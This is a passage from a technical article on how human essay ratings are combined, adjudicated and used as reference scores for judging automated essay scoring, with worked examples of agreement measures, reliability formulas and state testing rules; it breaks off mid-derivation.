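# Human reference scores in automated essay scoring: combining raters, adjudicating disagreement and judging machine accuracy

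## Raters, ratings and measures of agreement

Automated essay scoring uses software to score written essays, mostly in school examinations and language tests. Developers train these systems on essays that people have already scored, then judge them by how closely their scores match human scores on other essays. This method relies on each essay having a single human score, but many essays have two, which often differ.

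Suppose two trained teachers separately score an argument essay from the Regents examination in English, a test for high-school students in New York State. On a scale from 0 to 6, one gives it a 3 and the other a 4, and neither is careless. Under the New York State Education Department's *Directions for Scoring Regents Examinations* (2026), the student gets the average, 3.5. Another programme might report the higher rating, 4. If a machine also gives the essay a 4, its score is exactly right, half a point too high or a whole point too high, depending on whether the evaluator compares it with the higher rating, the average or the lower rating.

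A *rating* is the score one rater gives to one essay. A *resolved score* is the official score that a testing programme derives from its ratings by a stated rule. For example, New York derives 3.5 from a 3 and a 4. The *reference score* is the single human-derived score that an evaluator compares with the machine's score, and it may or may not be the resolved score.

### How trained raters reach different numbers

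A rubric describes what an essay must be like at each score level. The rubric in the New York State Education Department's *Educator Guide to the Regents Examination in English Language Arts* (2025) has four criteria: content and analysis, command of evidence, organisation and style, and control of conventions such as grammar and spelling. The essay's claim is "surface-level" at level 3 and "specific" at level 4, and its analysis of the sources goes from "emerging" to "appropriate". Errors hinder comprehension at level 3 but not at level 4.

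Two careful raters can draw those lines in different places. Even when they agree on every line, they can give different scores, because one essay may combine a specific claim with emerging analysis and clean grammar, and each rater has to reduce that mixture to one number. Raters can also disagree about how to apply a rule. An essay that uses fewer than three of the supplied sources can score no higher than 3, so two teachers who judge the writing alike may still give different scores if only one of them counts a passing mention as use.

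*Holistic scoring* gives one mark to a whole essay. Haswell and Elliot's definition, in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (2019), also requires that scorers try to apply the scale consistently and that the final score come from at least two independent ratings. In *trait scoring*, raters instead score selected aspects of the essay separately. In Texas's state tests, for example, each rater gives an essay 0 to 3 for Ideas and 0 to 2 for Conventions, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). A 0 for Ideas forces a 0 for Conventions, so a disagreement about Ideas can also cause one about Conventions.

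The scoring method affects scores, apart from any individual rater's habits. Haswell and Elliot recount that around 1934, Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten experienced teachers mark 75 essays by general impression and another 75, of similar quality and range, criterion by criterion. The impression marks covered more of the scale, and the criterion marks were more lenient.

Programmes try to narrow the differences by training raters. New York supplies two *anchor papers* for each score level. These are student essays that already have a score, each with a commentary that links passages to the wording of the rubric. Raters first read the task and plan their own answer. A trainer then takes them through the rubric and the anchor papers, and they score five practice papers alone before discussing the results. Training for the argument essay takes about three hours. Raters then spend four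 or five minutes scoring each essay.

Anchors help raters, but scoring still requires judgment. In the New York State Education Department's *Regents Exam in ELA Rating Guide* (2025), which used an earlier wording of the rubric, the commentary on one level-5 anchor credits the essay with "in-depth and insightful analysis", the rubric's phrase for a 6. One level-6 anchor has the occasional errors that the rubric places at level 5. Neither score is necessarily a mistake, since a holistic score weighs the whole essay. But a rater who studies these papers learns only roughly where the boundary between a 5 and a 6 lies.

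Some programmes also test the raters. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what American pupils know. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) required scorers of its longer written answers to qualify by scoring sets of 10 to 12 papers that already had assigned scores. They had to match those scores exactly on at least 90% of papers for two-point items and 70% for items with four to six points.

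*Double scoring* means having two raters score the same essay independently. New York does this for every essay. The two teachers swap bundles of 20 to 25 papers and record their ratings on separate sheets, leaving the papers unmarked so that the second rater can't see the first rater's judgements. Other programmes use double scoring mainly as a check. Palermo, in *The Quest for Consistency*, puts the usual share across US state programmes at 10–20% of written responses. When a programme double-scores only that share, the reference score for most responses comes from a single rater.

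### True score and error

Psychometrics, the theory of mental measurement, treats the gap between the two teachers as error around a common value. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes the classical model for essay ratings as

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $j$ gives to essay $i$, $T_i$ is the essay's *true score* and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error in that rating. The errors have an average of zero, they are uncorrelated with the true scores, and the errors of different raters on the same essay are uncorrelated with each other. (The last condition is a little weaker than full independence, but it is all that the results below need.)

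An essay's "true score" is its expected rating, the average it would receive over all the raters who might have scored it. The name is misleading because it does not refer to the actual quality of the writing. If every teacher in the pool gave extra credit for length, the true score would include that credit, and none of it would count as error in the model.

When the true score is defined this way and raters are assigned to essays at random, the average error is zero. The definition also makes errors uncorrelated with true scores. A particular teacher can be harsh on every paper, because the model requires only that harsh and lenient teachers cancel out over the pool. Only the assumption that raters are independent can really fail. It fails if the second teacher sees the first one's mark, which is why New York keeps the sheets apart. Training can also weaken independence. In *A Comparison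 of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, Stemler (2004) cites a warning by the psychometrician John Michael Linacre that training raters to force consensus may make their ratings less independent and threaten the validity of the scores.

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that is variance in true scores. For a single rating,

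$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

with $\sigma_T^2$ the variance of true scores across essays and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the errors. A reliability of 1 would mean ratings without error. Averaging several ratings raises reliability, because independent errors partly cancel.

Nobody can observe $T_i$, but double scoring makes it possible to estimate $\rho$. Two ratings of the same essay share the true score and, by assumption, nothing else, so their covariance across essays is $\sigma_T^2$. If the raters' errors are equally large, each set of ratings has variance $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation between the two raters, which equals $\rho$ and therefore estimates the reliability of one rater.

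Reliability also depends on the essays. The same teachers, making errors of the same size, will have lower reliability on a batch of very similar essays than on a mixed one, because $\sigma_T^2$ is smaller.

### Four measures on ten essays

Suppose two raters score ten essays from 1 to 6. Essay D is the one that got a 3 and a 4.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
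| First rater | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Second rater | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Exact agreement* is the percentage of essays on which the two ratings are identical. Here it is five out of ten, or 50%.

*Adjacent agreement* is the percentage of essays on which the ratings differ by no more than one point, including exact matches. Only essay G's ratings differ by more than that, so adjacent agreement here is 90%. On short scales, this measure makes raters look more consistent than they are. Two people choosing scores at random, with every level equally likely, would be within a point of each other 44% of the time on a six-point scale and 62.5% of the time on a four-point scale.

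The *Pearson correlation* measures how far the two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

Both raters average 3.5. The products of their deviations from that average sum to 15.5, and the squared deviations sum to 22.5 for the first rater and 16.5 for the second. So $r = 15.5/\sqrt{22.5 \times 16.5} = 0.80$.

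*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) corrects for chance and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\, O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\, E_{ab}}.$$

$O_{ab}$ is the number of essays that got a score of $a$ from the first rater and $b$ from the second. NCES displays these counts as a grid, with first readings in rows, second readings in columns and exact agreement along the diagonal. $E_{ab}$ is the expected count for the same cell if each rater's overall distribution of scores stayed the same but their ratings were independent. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by the number of essays.

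Some versions of the formula also divide every squared difference by the largest possible one, here 25, but this cancels and leaves QWK unchanged. The numerator is the sum of the squared differences in the table, which is 8. The denominator comes from pairing each of the first rater's ten scores with each of the second rater's ten. The squared differences over those 100 pairs sum to 390, and dividing by the number of essays gives 39. So $\kappa = 1 - 8/39 = 0.79$. Essay G accounts for half of the 8, because one two-point difference counts as much as four one-point differences once squared.

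Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, instead use weights that give partial credit for near misses, which produces the same result. The older unweighted kappa, which gives no credit for a near miss, would be only 0.38 on these ten essays.

The classical model also lets us estimate the size of the error. The difference between two ratings of one essay is the difference between their errors, so its variance is $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The mean squared difference in the table is 0.8, which makes $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ about 0.4 and the typical error of one rating about 0.6 of a point. Ten essays are far too few for a serious estimate, but with errors of about this size, one-point splits like the 3 and the 4 on essay D are routine.

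### High correlation with low agreement

Now let the second rater be exactly one point harsher than the first, every time.

| Essay | K | L | M | N | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation is a perfect 1.00 and exact agreement is 0%. Pearson's formula subtracts each rater's own average before it compares anything, so a constant difference in severity disappears. Students still feel it, particularly those near a pass mark. QWK comes out at 0.80, and a formula that Uto uses, slightly rearranged, shows where the missing fifth went:

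$$\kappa \approx \frac{r}{1 + \dfrac{(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2}{2 s_1 s_2}},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are each rater's mean and standard deviation. Uto treats this as an approximation; for whole-number ratings like these it is exact. The number that divides $r$ equals 1 only when the two raters have the same mean and the same spread. Otherwise it is larger, so QWK can never exceed a positive correlation.

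The spread of a rater's scores matters as much as the rater's severity. Stemler gives an example of 60 cases scored from 0 to 4 in which two judges correlate at 0.80 but agree exactly on only 47%. Their averages are almost the same, at 1.65 and 1.63, so adding a constant to one judge's scores would not remove the disagreement. The second judge uses the ends of the scale more often, giving 18 zeros and six 4s, while the first gives nine zeros and one 4.

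Agreement can also be high when correlation is low. In another of Stemler's examples, two judges rate 80 cases as 0 or 1, and both give a 0 to all but four. They agree on 96% of the cases, but the correlation is 0.39 because those four cases account for nearly all the variation and the judges disagree on three of them.

| Data | Exact | Within one point | Pearson | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten essays, A to J | 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
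| Five essays, K to O | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Stemler, 60 cases | 47% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Stemler, 80 cases | 96% | 100% | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Stemler reports the exact agreement and the correlation for those two examples; the other two columns follow from the published counts.

The first two rows have nearly the same QWK, but the disagreement comes from scattered errors in one case and from severity alone in the other. QWK also depends on the range of the scores. In an example from Doewes and colleagues, one rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 1 and 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to nearly 0.79, although they still disagree on the same essays by the same amounts. The wider spread raises the disagreement expected by chance, so the same two disagreements lower QWK less.

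Despite these criticisms, QWK is still widely used. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found it to be the most common measure in studies of language models as essay scorers. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) say it has been the field's standard for more than two decades, and show that it can be unstable or misleading depending on the number of essays, the balance of scores and the score range. Reporting a second measure alongside QWK is a partial remedy. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) adds adjacent agreement because the human and machine scores in that study both clustered around their averages, and the chance correction can distort QWK when that happens.

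The most important measure of agreement depends on what the ratings are for. In Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, a help page for rating-analysis software, Linacre notes that there is no generally agreed index. Agreement on the exact score matters for pass-fail decisions, and agreement on which essays are better matters for ranking. Linacre also asks whether a programme wants its raters to act as "rating machines", whose scores should match more than 90% of the time, or as independent experts, from whom some variation is normal.

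Human essay raters mostly fall well short of perfect agreement. Uto computed the QWK between pairs of human raters on two public datasets. It averaged 0.75, with a range of 0.63 to 0.85, on the Automated Student Assessment Prize essays, which are English essays on eight set tasks. It averaged 0.50 on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English. Pairs of raters from a pool of 26 scored those essays on six traits. Under the classical model, an average of 0.50 means that about half of the variance in a single ELLIPSE rating is error.

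## Averaging and summing several ratings

New York turns two ratings into one score by averaging them. Under the classical model, we can work out how much error this removes. If $k$ raters score essay $i$ independently, their mean is

$$\bar{X}_i = T_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Every rating contains the same true score, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, $k\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Dividing the sum by $k$ to get the mean divides this variance by $k^2$, so the error variance of the mean is $k\sigma_\varepsilon^2/k^2 = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k$, or $1/k$ of a single rating's.

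Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*, where $\rho$ is the reliability of one rating and $\rho_k$ that of the mean of $k$ ratings:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

If one rating has a reliability of 0.60 and a total variance of 1, then 0.60 of that variance is true-score variance and 0.40 is error. Averaging in a second rater's score halves the error variance to 0.20, which raises the reliability to 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

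| Raters | Error variance | Reliability of the mean | Gain from the last rater added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The gains keep shrinking. It takes six raters to reach 0.90 and thirteen to reach 0.95.

### More raters or more essays

An examination board has to score every essay, so a second rater doubles its scoring cost. Researchers collecting essays for a study can choose how to spend their ratings. Suppose they can afford 1,000 ratings and want to estimate the average true score of a large population of students. With $k$ ratings on each of $1000/k$ randomly chosen essays, the variance of their estimate is

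$$\frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}{1000/k} = \frac{k\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{1000},$$

which grows with $k$. At a single-rating reliability of 0.60, scoring 500 essays twice gives 1.6 times the variance of scoring 1,000 essays once.

Studies of other rating tasks, too, often find that it is better to rate more items than to collect more ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. In all 15 simulated settings in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used datasets of emotion labels, spreading a fixed budget across items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

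But the best split between more items and more ratings per item depends on what the ratings are for and how the analysis treats raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgments. Extra ratings per item helped more when the measure was mean absolute error, and extra items helped more when it was a count of wins. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), taking account of each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset.

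A researcher who spreads the budget widely still needs to double-score a sample in order to estimate rater error.

### Mean, sum, median and majority vote

The four common ways of combining ratings can give different scores.

| Ratings | Sum | Mean | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | none |
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 3, 3, 5 | 11 | 3.67 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

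If every essay has the same number of ratings, the sum is the mean multiplied by that number, so the sum and the mean have the same reliability and the same correlation with any other variable.

The median protects against a stray rating. If the 1 in the last row was a slip, the median of 4 is a better score than the mean of 3, but if that rater was the only one to notice that the essay had copied its sources, the median ignores the most useful rating. When errors follow a normal curve, the median of three ratings also has about 1.35 times the error variance of their mean, which makes it only slightly more precise than the mean of two ratings.

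Majority voting suits categories that have no order. On a score scale, it ignores how far apart the ratings are, so 3, 3, 5 and 3, 3, 1 both become 3. It also produces no score when two raters disagree, which is when a rule for combining ratings is most needed.

The mean also has the advantage of approaching the true score as a panel grows, because the classical model defines the true score as the average rating that the whole pool of raters would give. Suppose 60% of the raters in a pool would give an essay a 4 and the other 40% a 3. Its true score is 3.6. A growing panel's mean approaches 3.6, while its median and majority vote both settle on 4.

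None of these methods corrects for rater severity, so an essay that happens to get two harsh raters will get a low score under all of them. Stemler warns that simply averaging can give spurious results when raters rank cases alike but differ in severity. Statistical models can adjust for such differences, as a later section explains.

### Rounding and the length of the scale

Some programmes and datasets round the mean to a whole number. Rounding 3.5 up to 4 hides the raters' disagreement, because the essay then has the same score as one that got two 4s.

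Four of the ten essays in the previous section (A, C, D and I) have ratings one point apart, so their means end in .5. Rounding halves up raises the average reference score from 3.5 to 3.7, although no rater has become more lenient. Rounding halves to the nearest even number, the default in some software, avoids that shift here but gives the same score to essays with different ratings. Means of 1.5 and 2.5 both become 2, and means of 3.5 and 4.5 both become 4.

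Either way, four essays move by half a point, so the mean squared change is 0.1. Averaging two ratings had cut the estimated error variance from 0.4 to 0.2. If the rounding changes are unrelated to the raters' errors, rounding cancels about half of that reduction.

If the half points are left in place, a machine that produces only whole numbers can't match a reference score of 3.5, so its exact agreement on these ten essays can't exceed 60%.

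Summing avoids fractions. Two ratings from 1 to 6 add up to a score from 2 to 12, which has eleven levels instead of six. If a developer also doubles the machine's scores, correlation and QWK stay the same, but exact agreement becomes a stricter test once the machine's scores are rounded. For example, if the machine's unrounded prediction for essay D is 3.9, it rounds to 4 and matches the raters' rounded mean of 4. On the summed scale, the prediction is 7.8, which rounds to 8 and doesn't match the raters' total of 7. Agreement within one point also becomes stricter, because one point on the summed scale is half a point on the original. This matters for the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) essays, since some of their reference scores are sums.

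Asking raters to use a longer scale can affect agreement in a way that multiplying their scores does not. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three scales. The items came from general language benchmarks, not school essays. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. If the raters had simply multiplied their scores to fit each scale, agreement would have been the same on all three, apart from rounding.

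### Intraclass correlation

An *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates reliability by comparing the differences between essays with the differences between ratings of the same essay. Let $MS_B$ be $k$ times the variance of the essays' mean ratings, and let $MS_W$ be the average variance of the ratings within an essay. The simplest version has a single-rating form and an average-rating form:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{single}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)MS_W}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{average}} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B}.$$

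For the ten essays, $MS_B$ is 3.89 and $MS_W$ is 0.40, so the single form is 0.81 and the average form is 0.90. The single form estimates $\rho$ and the average form estimates $\rho_k$.

Readers need to know whether a study reports reliability for a single rater or for the mean of several. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), the same three raters scored 30 Korean essays. For organisation, the ICC was 0.621 for one rater and 0.831 for the mean of all three. The second figure follows from the first by the Spearman–Brown formula with $k = 3$.

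The formulas above are for *one-way* ICCs, which suit data where different, unidentified people scored different essays. Uto uses them for that reason. In many public datasets, it is unclear which raters scored which essays. Debelak and Ziegler (2026) point out in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* that the ASAP data don't show whether the same raters scored every essay, which makes agreement between the raters hard to interpret.

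When the same raters score every essay, a *two-way* ICC can separate severity from the remaining error. Its *absolute agreement* form counts differences in severity as error, and its *consistency* form leaves them out. With the other choices involved, there are ten forms in all, which *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* sets out in a table. Here are three of them for the small datasets from the previous section:

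| Single-rating ICC | Essays A to J (scattered errors) | Essays K to O (second rater always one point harsher) |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Two-way, consistency | 0.79 | 1.00 |

### Raters from a pool or a fixed pair

The right form depends on who would score the test if it were repeated. *Generalizability theory* takes this into account when estimating reliability. It divides the variance of scores into parts due to students, raters, tasks and their combinations, and the analyst then decides which parts would change the next time.

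Theorists call raters *random* if they are a sample from a pool, so that another student might get a different pair. Differences between the raters then count as error. On essays K to O, a student whose work went only to the harsher rater would lose a point by chance. If the same two people will always score everyone, the raters are *fixed*. Every student's average then includes the same half-point penalty, so the ranking is unaffected. The pair's particular tastes also become part of what the score measures. Reliability is usually higher for a fixed pair, but the estimate applies only to scores from those two people.

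The same distinction applies to writing tasks, where it can matter more. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed two human raters' scores on 120 texts, comprising two stories and two email replies from each of 30 learners of Chinese. For one rater scoring one email reply, reliability was 0.85 with the task held fixed, which is what a correlation between two raters on the same task estimates. It fell to 0.535 when the task could also vary, because students who did well on one email often did less well on the other.

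Extra raters can't remove that variation. With two tasks of each type, the variance components that Song and colleagues report imply a reliability of 0.76 for one rater, 0.81 for two and 0.83 for three. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.88. A reliability of 0.80 requires either one rater and four tasks of each type or two raters and two tasks of each type. Both designs take eight readings per student, but students write half as much in the second. These estimates are rough because they come from 30 students and two raters.

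### Eighty raters on the same responses

Few datasets have enough ratings to show the effect of a very large panel, and one that does consists of speech rather than writing. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed an archive in which 80 raters each scored the same 140 recordings of spoken English, mostly by Asian college students learning the language. Each recording is the first 90 seconds of a role-play in which the student asks a supervisor for permission to keep a part-time job. The raters scored each recording from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, including fluency, accuracy and logicality.

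*The ICNALE Global Rating Archives* (Ishikawa, 2024) describes a project that deliberately sought a wide range of English users as raters instead of a few experts. Of the 80 speech raters, 39 were English teachers and 12 had never rated student work before. For training, they read a guide and passed an online test. To exclude scoring that was too harsh, too lenient or too uniform, the project told raters to keep their average on each criterion between 4 and 6 and their standard deviation between 2 and 3.

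Uehara reports these results for fluency:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reliability of the 80-rater mean (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.979 |
| Average rank correlation between two raters | 0.393 |
| Rank correlation of one rater with the 80-rater mean, average | 0.621 |
| The same, for the median rater | 0.733 |
| Reliability of one rating, implied by the 0.979 | 0.371 |

Cronbach's alpha is the same as the consistency ICC for an average. The Spearman–Brown formula connects its value to the last row, since the mean of 80 ratings, each with a reliability of 0.371, has a reliability of 0.979. So a panel can produce a very stable ranking even when any two of its members agree only weakly. Differences in severity don't explain the weak agreement, because a rank correlation, like Pearson's, ignores a constant difference between raters. The average of 0.621 is below the median of 0.733, which suggests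 that a minority of raters agreed very poorly with everyone else.

The archive also contains 140 essays, each with scores from 80 raters. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, measured agreement on these essays with Krippendorff's alpha, which counts differences in severity as disagreement. Alpha was 0.297 for holistic scores. When they kept only the 12 raters whose scoring best fitted a statistical model of consistent rating, it rose to 0.579. The higher figure probably overstates agreement among the 12, because the same ratings were used to select them and to measure their agreement.

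The mean rating from a large panel can be more reliable than the mean from a smaller, more consistent one. If we treat the two alphas as rough single-rating reliabilities, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.97 for the mean of all 80 raters and 0.94 for the mean of the selected 12.

### Error that averaging leaves behind

The derivation at the start of this section assumed that raters' errors are uncorrelated. If the errors of any two raters on the same essay have a correlation of $c$, the error variance of the mean is

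$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

With $c = 0.2$, averaging ten raters' scores leaves 28% of a single rating's error variance, and adding more raters can't bring it below 20%. Double scoring won't reveal the shared error, because when both raters make the same mistake, their agreement rises and the mistake is counted as true-score variance. Averaging also can't remove a habit that the whole pool shares, such as giving extra credit for length. A later section covers this kind of shared error.

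Averaging repeated scores from a single language model does not correct its harshness, because a model that scores too harshly does so every time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score Portuguese essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Averaging two scores from the same model was enough to make its results consistent, but further repetition did not make them as accurate as human scores.

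## Third readings when two raters disagree

Ratings of 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 2 and 4, but many programmes would accept the average only for the first pair, because a two-point gap suggests that a rater made a mistake. For the second pair they obtain a further judgement, a step known as *adjudication*. A programme that adjudicates must decide which disagreements get another reading, who does the reading, and how to turn the ratings into one resolved score.

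### Which disagreements get another reading

Under the strictest rule, an essay gets a third reading whenever its two raters differ at all. In *EvoCowork* (2026), a test of how well AI systems do office work, two raters judge whether each output meets a list of requirements, and a third settles every requirement on which they differ. Another common rule is to add a third reading when the two scores are more than one point apart. *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, a short guide to judging systems, describes this as the usual practice when all ratings matter equally. A programme that only needs pass-fail decisions can reread just the essays that one rater passes and the other fails.

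These triggers lead to very different numbers of third readings. Of the ten essays in the first section, five received different ratings from the two raters, but only essay G, with a 4 and a 2, has a gap of two points. If a 4 is a pass, the raters disagree on whether essays D and G pass. They also rated essay I differently, but its 5 and 4 are both passes.

When raters score several traits, the programme also has to decide whether to compare trait scores or total scores. Suppose one rater gives an essay 1 for Ideas and 2 for Conventions, and another gives it 3 and 0. Both totals are 3, so a rule that triggers a third reading based on totals would miss two disagreements of two points each.

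### Who reads next

The third reader may come from the same pool as the first two. *EvoCowork* has panels of three and rotates the pairs, so every member sometimes adjudicates between the other two. Other programmes send the essay to a senior rater. The original raters can also resolve the disagreement themselves, as in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models. Its two creators scored all 4,134 responses. When they differed by two points or more on any dimension, they reviewed the scenario again, exchanged scores and written reasons, and agreed on a final score.

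A third reader who can't see the earlier ratings adds an independent rating, whose error partly cancels the errors in the others. If the reader knows that the first two gave a 2 and a 4, they may settle on 3 as a compromise, which adds little new information. If the raters discuss the essay instead, their ratings are no longer independent, but they can share what they noticed. When only one of them spotted that an essay had copied its sources, discussion can correct the other's rating, while a third blind reader might miss the copying too.

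### Five ways to combine the ratings

Suppose two raters give an essay a 2 and a 4, and a third reader gives it a 4.

*Rater mean* averages the two original ratings and needs no third reading. *Parity* averages the two original ratings and a third. *Tertium quid*, Latin for "a third something", averages the third rating with whichever original rating is closer to it and drops the other. *Expert replacement* replaces both original ratings with the expert's. In *discussion*, the original raters agree on a score, which may be one of their own ratings or a new one.

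| Rule | Third reader gives 4 | Third reader gives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater mean | 3 | 3 |
| Parity | 3.33 | 3 |
| Tertium quid | 4 | 2.5 or 3.5 |
| Expert replacement | 4 | 3 |
| Discussion | whatever the two raters agree on | whatever the two raters agree on |

The same three ratings can produce a 3, a 3.33 or a 4, depending on the rule for combining them. Tertium quid also needs a tie-breaking rule, because if the first two ratings are 2 and 4, a third rating of 3 is equally close to both. Always breaking ties upwards raises the average score.

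### The rules in Texas

Texas's state tests add the two ratings unless they differ widely, in which case an expert's score replaces them. In spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency, an automated engine scored about 3.2 million essays, and 29% of them also went to human scorers. The human scorers didn't see the engine's scores, and their scores became the official ones.

Two people rate each of these essays separately for Ideas and for Conventions. If their ratings on a trait are the same or one point apart, the agency adds them. If the ratings are further apart, an expert rates that trait and the agency doubles the expert's rating. An essay with a 1 and a 2 for Ideas therefore gets 3 points out of 6. An essay with a 1 and a 3 gets 6 points if the expert gives it a 3, and 2 points if the expert gives it a 1.

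Because a 0 for Ideas forces a 0 for Conventions, a small disagreement about Ideas can send the Conventions ratings to an expert. For example, one rater might give 0 for both, while the other gives 1 for Ideas and 2 for Conventions. The Ideas ratings stand because they are adjacent, but the Conventions ratings go to an expert because they are two points apart.

Doubling the expert's rating puts it on the same scale as the sum of two ratings but doesn't make it as precise as two independent ratings. Averaging two independent ratings halves the error variance, so replacing them with the expert's rating improves on their average only if the expert's error variance is less than half an ordinary rater's.

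Only a quarter of the short answers that go to human scorers get a second reading. If the two scores differ at all, an expert scores the response, and the expert's score replaces the first reader's.

The engine's developers trained one essay model on the first raters' scores and another on the second raters' scores, then combined the two models' outputs. The raters gave these scores before adjudication, but the developers tested the engine against resolved scores. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Grade 3 Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026), two different scorers still score each essay, and their scores can add up to 10 points.

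### What a large gap reveals

The gap between two ratings is a poor guide to the accuracy of their average, so adjudicating large gaps may not concentrate effort on the least accurate scores. Suppose an essay's true score is 3 and each rater is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Ratings of 2 and 4 average to the true score, while two ratings of 2 or two ratings of 4 agree but give an average that is one point off.

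| Ratings | Average | Error of the average | Third reading after a two-point gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | −1 | no |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 4 and 2 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | +1 | no |

The programme gives an essay a third reading only when the average of the first two scores is already right. When both raters make the same mistake, their scores agree and the essay doesn't get a third reading.

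Real errors vary in size, but the problem remains. The error of the average depends on the sum of the two errors, $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, and the gap is their difference, $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, then

$$\text{Cov}(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2,\ \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 - \sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 0.$$

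If the errors are also normally distributed, this zero covariance means that their sum and difference are independent. A large gap between the two ratings then indicates that at least one is far off, but it gives no information about the error of their average.

This limits how much even a perfect adjudicator could improve the scores. In the ten-essay example, a two-point trigger sends 10% of the essays to a third reading. If an infallible expert replaced the scores of those essays, the error variance of the averages would fall by about 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, and their reliability would rise from about 0.90 to 0.91.

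With an ordinary third rater, tertium quid can make scores worse. *The Computer as a Silent Partner* (2018), a simulation study, points out that the mean of two ratings from the same distribution is an unbiased estimate of the true score, and that replacing one of them under tertium quid increases the error variance. We can work out by how much. Let $m$ be the average of the two original errors and $g$ the gap, so that the original errors are $m + g/2$ and $m - g/2$. Let $u$ be the distance from the original average to the third rating. Tertium quid picks the original rating on the same side as $u$, so its error is

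$$m + \frac{u}{2} \pm \frac{g}{4},$$

with a plus sign if $u$ is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. For normal errors, the mean square of this is

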